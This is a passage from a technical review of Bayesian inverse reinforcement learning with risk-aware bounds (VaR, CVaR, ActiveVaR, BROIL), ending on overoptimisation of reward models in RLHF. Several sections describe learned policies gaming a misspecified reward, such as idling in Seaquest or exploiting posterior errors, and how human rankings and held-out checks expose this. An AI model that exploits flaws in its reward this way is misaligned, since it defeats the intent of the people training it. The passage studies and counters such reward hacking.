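Brown and colleagues tried this with the MAP policy and the idle No-Op policy. They ranked one MAP episode above the 12 original demonstrations and one No-Op episode below them, then ran the sampler again.

| Policy | True score | 0.05-VaR before | 0.05-VaR after | Predicted mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 15.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
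| C | 27.7 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| D | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.3 |
| MAP | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 | 606.8 |
| No-Op | 0.0 | 1.0 | −13.5 | −5.0 |

Both the mean and the lower quantile now put all six policies in order of their true scores. A single episode has this much influence because it is long. If a reward function gives the MAP episode a return of −370 and a demonstration a return of 10, the new ranking has a probability of about e⁻³⁸⁰ under the model, so the sampler almost never accepts that reward function. The MAP policy's quantile improved mostly because its mean rose by 509. Its standard deviation, under the normal approximation, fell only from 285 to 193.

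The researchers re-evaluated the same two policies they had just ranked, so the result shows that the method incorporates a correction but does not show that it generalises from one. The method might still miss a different hack. A mistaken ranking would also have moved the estimates a long way in the wrong direction, especially as the likelihood treats each new episode as 12 separate comparisons with the originals.

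The published prior requires the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a return of at least zero, which can cause a problem for anyone repeating the repair. The No-Op episode now ranks lowest, and applying the restriction to it would force every sampled reward to give the hack a non-negative return. The policy's predicted mean return is negative, so the researchers presumably left the restriction on the original worst demonstration or dropped it.

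### Seaquest needed someone to notice the problem

In Seaquest, the idle policy's lower quantile was 842.5, which did not indicate a problem. Brown and colleagues found the hack because they deliberately tested a policy that does nothing and could see that it scored no points.

They then ranked a 3,000-step segment of idle play below the demonstrations and ran the sampler again.

| Policy | True score | Predicted mean after | 0.05-VaR after |
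|---|---|---|---|
| A | 338.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 827.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| C | 872.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| D | 887.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| No-Op | 0.0 | −321.7 | −578.2 |

One ranking was probably enough because the segment was so long. The original posterior gave roughly 0.025 per step for survival, so 3,000 idle steps would have earned about 75, more than D earned in a whole episode. Ranking those steps last contradicts any reward function that depends mostly on time survived.

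The correction removed the hack but made the real players hard to tell apart. D's predicted mean fell from 55.8 to 3.2, below B's, although D scores 7% more points. Both estimates now order four of the six checkpoint pairs correctly, down from five. A few more rankings among ordinary episodes might restore the order, but Brown and colleagues did not report trying this.

They conclude that the Seaquest result supports keeping a person in the loop. A sensible routine would be to rank an episode of idling, one of losing as fast as possible, and one of the policy someone intends to use, regardless of their quantiles.

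### Asking where the policy could lose the most

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) introduced ActiveVaR, a method that automatically chooses which question to ask in problems small enough for Bayesian IRL.

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior, given the demonstrations so far.
2. Find the optimal policy for the MAP reward.
3. For every state and every sampled reward, subtract the value of this policy from the value of the best policy, with both starting in that state.
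4. Take a high quantile of these losses for each state, such as the 0.95-VaR.
5. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in the state with the highest quantile.
6. Add the answer to the data and repeat until the highest quantile falls below a threshold ε.

In a second version, the robot acts out its policy from the chosen state and the person marks which parts were good and which were bad. This is easier for someone who can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it.

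Using loss to choose queries focuses them on uncertainty that affects decisions. In one example gridworld, every route from the rightmost cells crosses blue terrain. The learner is uncertain how bad blue terrain is, but knowing would not change its route from those cells. ActiveVaR makes one query in that area and the next at a cell beside yellow terrain. An older method by Lopes and colleagues, which selects queries by uncertainty about the demonstrator's action probabilities, queries beside blue terrain a second time.

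#### Results in gridworlds and table setting

In 8 × 8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced policy loss faster than either the method by Lopes and colleagues or random questions. When the person critiqued eight-step trajectories instead, a method called ARC, which chooses questions by expected information gain, learned more from each one. But one round of ARC took 865.7 seconds, compared with 0.0101 seconds for ActiveVaR. (The paper's conclusion describes this as three orders of magnitude, but the times differ by a factor of nearly 86,000.)

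Random questions were only slightly worse than ActiveVaR in the critique test. Brown, Cui and Niekum think this is because the features were dense, so the learner could get useful information from almost any state. In another gridworld, where a barrier made informative states harder to find by chance, random questions required 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst actual loss below 0.01.

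The researchers also taught a robot where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot generated 50 random layouts and asked about the one with the highest 0.95-VaR of placement error. Placement error is the distance between the robot's chosen position and the best position under each sampled reward. Over 100 trials with simulated demonstrations, these questions led to smaller errors than random questions did, and the 0.95-VaR stayed above the worst actual error.

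#### When the riskiest state is the wrong place to ask

A large loss from one state may come from a mistake that the policy makes later. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two decisions in a row. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2. In the second, one earns 10 and the other −10. The learner knows these rewards but not which action earns which.

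With γ = 0.9, a policy that gets both decisions wrong loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state, while the most it can lose from the second is 20. ActiveVaR therefore asks about the first decision. If episodes are equally likely to start in either state, the answer reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second decision would have reduced it to 1. (The published calculation gives half the worst-case losses, 11 and 10, which leads to the same choice.)

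One remedy is to measure the immediate loss, V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s)), which is the value lost by taking the policy's action once and then acting optimally. Its worst-case value is 4 in the first state and 20 in the second, so the learner would request data for the second state, where it is more useful.

### Asking the most informative question

Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about some quantity. An unpredictable answer is not necessarily informative. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely and both predict that the demonstrator will go left or right with equal probability. The demonstrator's choice is unpredictable, but it provides no information about which reward function is correct. If one reward function instead predicts left with 90% probability and the other predicts right with 90% probability, the choice is just as hard to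 predict, but on average it provides 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the correct reward function.

A method by Kweon and colleagues has this problem because it queries the states where the demonstrator's actions are least predictable. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues tested it in a gridworld with a "jail" cell that the agent can't leave, where every action has the same result. The method queried the jail every time, which yielded no useful information. Two methods based on expected information gain (EIG) found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

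Reward-EIG, the simpler of these methods, chooses questions to learn about the reward itself. It suits people who want to understand the demonstrator, but it can ask exactly how bad a state is even when the policy already avoids that state. PAC-EIG instead chooses questions to learn whether the policy's action in each state is optimal, nearly optimal or clearly worse than each alternative.

It compares individual actions because the total loss can be certain even when the best action isn't. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and two others earn 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The safe action has the highest expected value, but it is certain to earn 50 less than the best action. Because that loss is already known, a method that sought information only about the total loss would have no reason to ask for more data.

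#### How the methods compare

ActiveVaR performed about as well as the information-based methods, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG, in 8 × 8 gridworlds where episodes could start anywhere. The three also performed similarly in 10 × 10 gridworlds with only two possible starting states, but a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it did much better, reaching zero true loss by question 50. The weighting seems to matter more here than whether questions are chosen by risk or by information.

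The large speed advantage over ARC does not apply to these newer methods. In the 2025 comparison, every method chose a question in less than 0.03 seconds, while sampling the posterior took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per round.

QVIRL, the variational method from 2026, makes it possible to ask such questions in larger environments. Bajgar and colleagues first used it with Reward-EIG in gridworlds, asking up to 30 questions and getting a five-step demonstration for each. QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, a slower MCMC method, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 questions. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty doesn't update enough to identify useful questions, which is consistent with its poor calibration on similar gridworlds.

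In the Lunar Lander simulation, the learner started with one expert trajectory and could request ten-step demonstrations from any of 100 candidate states. Over 10 runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR clearly outperformed random requests. The candidate states all came from expert data, so the experiment does not test requests for demonstrations in situations an expert would avoid.

### When to stop collecting demonstrations

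The threshold ε in ActiveVaR also works as a stopping rule, but a limit on raw loss is hard to choose because learned rewards have no natural unit. Brown, Cui and Niekum suggest dividing the loss by the best policy's value. The result then depends on where zero is set on the value scale. If the best policy has a value of 10 and the current one has a value of 8, the loss is 20%. Adding 100 to every policy's value reduces it to less than 2%.

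Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the policy with random behaviour instead:

normalised loss = (V\* − V^π) / (V\* − V^random).

An optimal policy has a loss of 0 and a random one has a loss of 1. Adding a constant to every value or multiplying all values by a positive number does not change the loss. The learner calculates the loss under each sampled reward and stops when a 95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR is at or below ε.

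A small normalised loss can still permit a very bad policy when random actions are catastrophic. If the best policy is worth 10 and random behaviour is worth −990, a normalised loss of 0.1 permits a policy worth −90. In such settings, ε has to be much smaller than the 0.1 to 0.5 that Trinh and colleagues tested.

#### Tests of the stopping rule

They compared their rule with two simple alternatives in a gridworld, a driving simulator, Lunar Lander and a navigation task with lava. One stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy matches a held-out set of demonstrations.

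In the gridworld and driving tasks, the bound had an F1 score close to 1, a measure that penalizes both stopping too early and continuing unnecessarily. The rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than using a held-out set. Stopping once the policy no longer changed needed slightly fewer, but it was much less accurate because several similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged.

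Older bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality would be useless as stopping rules. For a normalised loss of 0.1, Trinh and colleagues calculate that Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1,624,056 demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires 3,654,126. Trinh and colleagues' own bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations in a 5 × 5 gridworld. When they chose demonstrations with ActiveVaR, they needed them in about 13% fewer states than with random selection.

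The rule wrongly classified the data as sufficient less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In a user study with ε set to 0.3, eleven people taught policies for a gridworld and a driving task. The rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% and 25% of the states, while the alternatives needed between 45% and 69%. Participants gave its policies higher average ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study reports ratings rather than true losses, so it doesn't directly test whether the bounds held.

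Checking the bound after every demonstration doesn't invalidate the Bayesian guarantee, which applies to whatever data the learner has when it stops. Sampling error is more of a problem, because each new run of the sampler gives a noisy bound another chance to fall below ε by luck. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with a longer chain before stopping.

#### A guarantee that learning will finish

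Bajgar, Gould and colleagues call a policy probably approximately correct (PAC) if the posterior probability that its loss is at most ε is at least 1 − δ. This is equivalent to the (1 − δ)-VaR of its loss being at most ε. They prove that PAC-EIG eventually produces such a policy even when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

The proof first shows that if no policy meets the condition, there is some state where the current policy has a real chance of making a costly mistake. A demonstrator would behave differently there depending on whether the policy's action is right, so asking must provide at least a certain amount of information. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and therefore can't go on asking forever. For |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of questions is at most

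4 ln(3) |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / (δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²).

For the 10 × 10 gridworld with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 9 trillion questions. The version weighted by visits met the condition within 50 questions. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues don't claim that the formula is tight. It is useful in practice because it guarantees that PAC-EIG won't get stuck the way the method by Kweon and colleagues did. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known dynamics, and a demonstrator who follows the softmax model with a known β. The probability in the condition is calculated from the posterior, so a badly calibrated posterior can meet the condition too early.

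#### Stopping when the best policy is unknown

These loss-based rules are impractical for the Atari games because they require the best policy for every sampled reward. Trinh and colleagues instead propose stopping data collection when the policy improves on an existing baseline policy by a chosen percentage with high confidence. With linear rewards, the improvement under weights w is w·(Φ_π − Φ_base), so calculating it for a given w requires only the feature counts of the two policies. They divide the improvement by the baseline's value, which stops making sense if that value is zero or negative, so the plain difference is safer in those cases. A baseline still doesn't replace human rankings, because under the original Seaquest posterior, doing nothing would have passed as a huge improvement on checkpoint D.

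## Choosing and training policies by their predicted worst case

Once data collection ends, developers can choose among existing policies by comparing their predicted worst cases, or train a new policy to make its own predicted worst case as good as possible. Training can find better policies, but it also makes the estimate less useful as a check on the result.

### Ranking three driving policies from one demonstration

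Brown and Niekum tested policy selection in a driving simulator where a car overtakes slower traffic on a three-lane highway. At each step, the car can keep its lane or move left or right, even off the road. The reward has six features, one for each lane, one for each of the two off-road strips, and one for collisions. The learner saw one 100-step demonstration, in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. It then had to rank three policies that all stay on the road. "Right-safe" avoids other cars and prefers the right-hand lane, "on-road" changes lanes at random and ignores other cars, and "nasty" tries to hit them.

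| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR of policy loss | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

A smaller bound on loss is better, so the 0.95-VaR ranks the policies correctly. The feature-count bound, which assumes the worst possible reward, ranks the safest policy last.

Discounted step counts show how a lane preference outweighs collisions. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 10, and the demonstrator spends about 3.3 of them in each lane. A policy that spends 8.8 in the right-hand lane differs from the demonstrator by 5.5, which is right-safe's bound. If the collision figures are counts per 100 steps, nasty has a discounted collision count of about 4.3, close to its bound of 4.11.

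The reward that gives right-safe its 5.51 penalizes only the right-hand lane. A demonstrator with that reward would have left the lane and stayed out, but the actual demonstrator kept returning, so the posterior gives such rewards little probability. It gives much more to rewards that penalize collisions, because the demonstrator always avoided collisions. Right-safe does well under those rewards.

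The margin between right-safe and on-road is only 0.24, although one never crashes and the other often does. The figures are averages over 20 runs, so the ranking of these two may have been wrong in some runs.

### Improving a policy one state at a time

Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid with a goal in the centre, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The robot had to reach the goal from a second starting cell as well, where no demonstration began. Brown and Niekum started with the policy that was best under the most likely reward. They tried every change of action in a single cell, kept the one that most reduced the 0.99-VaR of policy loss, and repeated this until no single change helped. The final policy avoided the red cells and was more cautious about them than the original.

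This kind of hill climbing suits only small problems. In a grid of 81 cells with four moves, each round compares 243 altered policies under every sampled reward. The search can also get stuck. A detour may need new actions in three cells at once, and changing any one alone may make the policy worse.

Optimising a quantile exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. A quantile is also a poor training target because it doesn't depend on how bad the values below it are, such as the −22 for the parcel robot's long route. An optimiser searching thousands of candidates will tend to find policies whose worst losses lie just beyond the quantile.

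### BROIL: a weighted sum of mean and tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik therefore used CVaR, the average over the worst cases. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), finds the policy that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)].

Here R is drawn from the reward posterior, ψ measures performance (usually the policy's value), and α = 0.95 selects the worst 5%. Setting λ = 1 gives the best policy for the mean reward, and setting λ = 0 optimizes only the tail.

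The mean and the CVaR have the same units, so λ sets the trade-off between them. Giving up one unit of the mean is worthwhile if it raises the CVaR by at least λ/(1 − λ) units, which is 1 at λ = 0.5, 4 at λ = 0.8 and 0.25 at λ = 0.2.

The calculation becomes manageable if one optimises visit counts instead of action probabilities. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value under a sampled reward Rᵢ is then vᵢ = Σ u(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a), which is linear in u. If reward i has probability pᵢ, the problem is to choose u, σ and z to maximise

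λ Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ + (1 − λ) [σ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)],

subject to three sets of constraints:

- zᵢ ≥ σ − vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0, which make zᵢ the shortfall of vᵢ below σ.
- u(s, a) ≥ 0.
- Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a) for every state s′, where p₀ gives the starting probabilities. Visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere.

Everything here is linear, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the best policy overall and cannot get stuck as hill climbing can. Dividing each u(s, a) by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action. (The standard form in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the shortfall term. It has to be a minus, or the objective could grow without limit.)

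The method took about two minutes on a laptop for a gridworld with 3,600 states, not counting the time to sample the posterior. It needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities.

### A mixed route for the parcel robot

Three of the parcel robot's ten rewards penalize driving on grass, and one penalizes traffic. BROIL can send the robot over the grass or through traffic, or choose between the two routes at random.

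| Share of trips by the long route | Value, three grass rewards | Value, traffic reward | Value, other six | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 11.75 | 8.75 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | −22 | 8 | 5 | −7 |

Taking the long route a quarter of the time gives a higher CVaR than either route alone. Compared with always taking the short route, it lowers the mean by 1.25 and raises the CVaR by the same amount, so BROIL selects this mixture for any λ below 0.5 and the short route for any λ above it. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore has no effect on the policy, but raising it further to 0.6 changes the policy abruptly. For this reason, it is better to compute the policies for a range of λ and compare their means and CVaRs than to pick one value in advance.

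The mixture is a hedge only over many trips. A policy's value averages over the robot's random choices, so the 4.25 under the traffic reward is an average of many 13s and some −22s. If the robot makes only one delivery, it still has a 25% chance of getting −22 under that reward.

### Absolute value or regret against the demonstrator

BROIL can measure performance by the policy's own value or by baseline regret, which is the policy's value minus the demonstrator's under the same reward. Despite the name, higher baseline regret is better. In practice, BROIL estimates the demonstrator's value from the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The choice of measure makes no difference at λ = 1, because subtracting the demonstrator's mean value shifts every policy's mean by the same amount. It matters in the tail because it changes which rewards count as the worst cases.

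Suppose the parcel robot's demonstrator always took the long route. A real demonstration would change the probabilities of the ten rewards, but this example keeps them equally likely to isolate the effect of the measure. Compared with the demonstrator, the short route is 5 worse under the three grass rewards, 5 better under six others and 35 better under the traffic reward. The robot can avoid doing worse under the grass rewards only by copying the demonstrator. For λ below 0.5, the regret version therefore always takes the long route, while the absolute version takes it a quarter of the time.

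With linear rewards, regret equals w·(μ(π) − μ_E), where μ_E holds the demonstrator's feature counts. As Javed and colleagues explain, a feature that the policy encounters as often as the demonstrator adds nothing to the risk, even if its weight is very uncertain. When data are limited, the regret version therefore keeps the policy close to demonstrated behaviour, except where the posterior assigns a high probability to another behaviour being better.

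Measuring regret relative to the demonstrator is sensible if the demonstrator was competent. If the demonstrator was poor, a good regret score means only that the policy is unlikely to be much worse than the demonstrator. The feature counts may also be inaccurate if they come from only one or two demonstrations. The absolute version doesn't depend on the demonstrator's quality in this way, but it can recommend behaviour that nobody demonstrated if that behaviour has an acceptable value under most of the sampled rewards.

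### BROIL against risk-neutral and max-min planning

Brown, Niekum and Petrik tried the absolute version on a machine that ages through four states. In each state, the owner can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing at an uncertain cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its chance of a very large cost grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs and used α = 0.99. The policy never replaces parts when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always does in the fourth. Their plots show a large gain in CVaR for a small loss in the mean.

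Their other test was a gridworld with red and white cells of unknown cost and an exit in one corner. One demonstration reached the exit over white cells, but it didn't show what to do in the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. The researchers drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior, set α = 0.95 and compared BROIL with two older methods. Maximum entropy IRL is risk-neutral and matches the demonstrator's feature counts while acting as randomly as possible. LPAL, a max-min method, plans for the worst possible reward, even if the demonstration makes that reward unlikely.

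At λ = 0, the regret version of BROIL avoided red cells completely. The absolute version crossed one because some sampled rewards penalized white cells nearly as much as red ones, so a long detour over white cells would add up to a large penalty. LPAL also avoided red cells, but its objective of closely matching the demonstrator's feature counts sometimes made it take a long time to leave the grid. Maximum entropy IRL sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit.

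BROIL had a better combination of mean and CVaR than either older method, but this was almost inevitable because the comparison used the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, and no true reward. For any policy, some setting of λ gives a BROIL policy that is at least as good on both measures under the same samples. The experiment shows what behaviour the objective produces, but not whether the demonstrator would prefer it. The paper warns that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

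### Extending the objective to policy gradients

Linear programming cannot handle continuous states or unknown dynamics. Javed and colleagues adapted the objective to policy gradient methods, which run a policy and then adjust it to make the actions that led to better results than usual more likely. Their version, PG-BROIL, repeats the following steps.

1. Record a batch of episodes with the current policy.
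2. Compute the policy's average return v₁, …, v_N under each of the N sampled rewards.
3. Find σ by trying each of these values in the CVaR formula and keeping the one that gives the maximum.
4. For each action, compute its advantage under every reward, which is how much better it is than the policy's usual choice in that state.
5. Add up the advantages, multiplying each by the probability of its reward and by λ, or by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the reward's value vᵢ is at or below σ.
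6. Update the policy to make actions with a high total more likely.

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, a reward in the tail has a multiplier of 10.5, and every other reward has one of 0.5. If there are 100 equally likely rewards, the worst five have slightly more influence than the other 95 combined. PG-BROIL needs more computation than ordinary training because it scores every episode under every reward, but it doesn't need more episodes.

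#### Tests with a known distribution of rewards

The researchers first specified the distribution themselves instead of learning it. In one task, a robot can reach its goal by crossing a grey area or going around it. Each step in the area earns −500 with 5% probability, −40 with 5%, 0 with 20%, 40 with 30% and 50 with 40%. (The printed formula subtracts these numbers, but the text makes clear that the negative ones are penalties.) The average is +5, but the average of the worst 10% is −270. With a high λ, the robot drove straight through, and with a low λ it took a longer path around almost all the area. Lower values of λ also produced more cautious behaviour in two other tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with an arm.

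Training became unreliable near λ = 0. In the navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2, although λ = 0 is supposed to give the highest CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect that the cause is the abrupt change in a reward's multiplier when it enters or leaves the tail. They also tried the entropic risk measure, which changes smoothly, and got similar results, so abrupt changes may not be the only cause.

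#### Tests with rewards learned from preferences

In TrashBot, a simulated robot has to collect litter in a white area and stay out of the grey border. The learner received three preferences between pairs of human demonstrations. In Reacher, an arm has to reach a target. The learner received five preferences. None of the Reacher demonstrations entered a certain region of the tabletop, but in the test that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The table gives averages per episode.

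| Method | TrashBot: litter collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Preference-based RL | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

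Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. GAIL rewards the learner for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the demonstrations, and RAIL is a version of GAIL that guards against episodes that go badly by chance. Preference-based RL uses only the most likely reward. The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, because both methods use a Bayesian REX posterior and differ mainly in whether they account for the tail.

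In TrashBot, including the tail in the objective made the robot collect more litter. The preferred demonstrations spent more time in the white area, so the mean reward weighted being there about as heavily as collecting litter, and a robot could get a high mean reward by staying put. However, many of the sampled rewards penalized being in the white area. A robot that also had to do well under those rewards couldn't rely on staying there, so it collected litter. The worst-case objective corrected for the misleading correlation because the posterior contained rewards that didn't reflect it.

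The benefit in Reacher is different. The preferences contain no information about the unvisited region, so weights of +0.3 and −0.3 fit them equally well. With a symmetric prior, the exact posterior mean would be zero, so the positive mean that led the Bayesian REX policy into the region was probably sampling error. PG-BROIL avoided the region because half of the plausible rewards penalize it.

In the Atari game Boxing, given three preferences between poor demonstrations, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points, while the five other methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. The mean reward favored landing punches but did not account for the risk of being hit. The policy trained with PG-BROIL tried both to land punches and to avoid being hit.

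These tests measure what the policies did, so they are better evidence than BROIL's comparison under its own posterior, but they are small. Reacher and Boxing used three training runs each, and in Reacher the difference in steps at the target is tiny compared with the variation between episodes. The TrashBot and Boxing results also use the best value of λ (0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other), which someone who doesn't know the true objective could not identify.

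The comparison also lacks a policy trained for the single worst reward in the posterior. The closest is GAIL, which Brown, Niekum and Petrik classify as optimising for a regularised worst case. The results are therefore stronger evidence for accounting for the tail than for choosing CVaR over a stricter worst-case rule.

### How much caution costs

The 100 random gridworlds that Bajgar and colleagues used to measure calibration also show how much cautious training reduces return. The table compares policies trained on the mean return with policies trained on CVaR, all scored under both the true reward and ValueWalk's posterior. As before, returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100 under the true reward.

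| Policy | True return | Posterior mean | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, trained on mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, trained on CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, trained on mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, trained on CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, trained on mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, trained on CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal policy | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
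| Random policy | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

With ValueWalk, training on CVaR raised the CVaR by only 2.2 and lowered the posterior mean by 4.4. Given these changes, the cautious policy is preferable only if λ is below about one third. The true return hardly changed, so training on CVaR did almost no harm here, but it also had little benefit.

The effect is probably small because the prior gives unvisited states an average reward of −1. Maximising the mean already discourages visiting them, so accounting for the tail adds little. In the grey area of the navigation task, by contrast, the risky option had a slightly better mean, and risk aversion changed the policy completely. Risk-averse training has the largest effect when optimising the mean and optimising the tail lead to different behaviour.

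The truly optimal policy has a CVaR of −4.1 because it goes through states that no demonstration visited, where the posterior allows for negative rewards. Selecting by CVaR would reject it for a policy that earns 75.8, but selecting by the posterior mean would reject it too. Most of the 24 points that the ValueWalk policies lose therefore come from missing information rather than caution. Changing λ cannot recover those points, but more demonstrations in the unvisited states could.

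AVRIL is an exception to the usual trade-off between CVaR and mean return. In Bajgar and colleagues' results, optimising CVaR raised AVRIL's mean return from 5.4 to 27.1 and its true return by 59 points, although they write that it lowered the mean return for all methods. AVRIL's reward distribution is so inaccurate that the policy trained on its mean did worse than acting at random. Optimising CVaR limited the damage, but a more accurate posterior would have helped much more.

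### When the training target is also the test

A lower quantile can serve as a check on a policy that was produced without using it. But when a policy is trained on the quantile or CVaR, the optimiser searches for policies with a high estimate, and an estimate can be high because the policy is good or because the posterior is wrong about it. A search that covers more policies is more likely to find such errors.

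If the posterior were exact, the Bayesian guarantee would also cover policies chosen from the data. In practice, training can exploit errors from three sources, each of which needs a different check: too few sampled rewards, inaccurate feature counts, and a wrong model of the person or the reward.

#### New reward samples and new episodes

BROIL's machine-replacement test used 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99, so only 20 rewards made up the tail. A flexible policy can do well under those 20 without doing well under other rewards from the same part of the posterior. As a rough guide, if 1,000 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the policy that looks best will appear about 3.2 better than it is.

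The remedy is to recompute the finished policy's CVaR on a second set of rewards, drawn with a separate run of the sampler and kept out of training. With linear rewards this takes seconds. If the CVaR is much lower on this set than on the training set, the policy has fitted its training samples. Recording new episodes at the same time removes the similar bias from noisy feature counts. Someone who uses the second set to choose λ or decide when to stop training needs a third set for the final estimate.

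#### A second posterior

New samples from the same posterior contain the same modelling mistakes. A more demanding check is to fit a second posterior using different demonstrations, newly trained features, and perhaps a different β or prior. A policy that exploits a flaw in one feature network is less likely to benefit from the same flaw in another.

The 2026 gridworld results include a check of this kind. Under ValueWalk's posterior, training on the tail of QVIRL's posterior barely raised the CVaR and lowered the mean by 16.8 points. ValueWalk's cautious policy had no outside test, because its score came from the same posterior it was trained on.

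Splitting a small set of demonstrations leaves few comparisons for each posterior. Twelve ranked demonstrations provide 66 comparisons, but two separate sets of six provide only 15 each. Both posteriors may also learn the same misleading correlation. In Seaquest, the rewards learned from both halves of the demonstrations would probably favor survival, and training on the tail would have encouraged idling. In Beam Rider, where the idle policy had a very poor lower quantile, the same training would have discouraged idling.

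#### Fresh human rankings

Only new evidence about what people want can expose a mistake that both posteriors share. After training, evaluators can pick random episodes of the new policy and ask people who haven't seen the predicted returns to rank them against good demonstrations. The comparisons should include late parts of long episodes, where the policy may behave in ways that no demonstration covered.

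If nearly all the sampled rewards favour the new policy, a few agreements from human judges only weakly support that prediction. Even if people preferred the new policy only 80% of the time, ten agreements in a row would still occur with a probability of 11%, and it would take 14 in a row to bring this below 5%. A single disagreement would be much more informative.

The new rankings can then be used to update the posterior before another round of training. Rankings used this way can't independently test the resulting policy, so each round also needs some held-out rankings.

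## Lower bounds on reward in language-model training

Developers of language models also train policies against a learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, usually through the Bradley–Terry model that Bayesian REX also uses. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

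Language-model training differs from the Atari work in three ways. The reward model reads a whole answer and gives it one score, so there are no feature counts to add up over thousands of steps. Training pushes the policy hard towards whatever the reward model overrates. There is also no game score to check against, so researchers often use a much larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to judge policies trained on reward models of at most 1.3 billion. Researchers use such tests to detect overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the gold score starts to fall.

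Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the average score. The penalty is a coefficient η (often written β) times the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

### One doubtful answer or a doubtful policy

A policy's value under one reward function is its average score over all prompts. Finding the lower quantile of that value requires averaging the scores under each sampled reward function, then taking the quantile of those averages. Most RLHF methods instead calculate a cautious score for each answer and average those scores.

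Suppose two reward models are equally plausible and a policy answers two prompts. If one model scores the answers 4 and 0 and the other scores them 0 and 4, the policy's value (its mean score) is 2 under both models. If instead one model scores both answers 4 and the other scores both 0, the policy's value could be 0. Each answer's lowest score is 0 in both cases, so the lowest scores alone cannot distinguish them.

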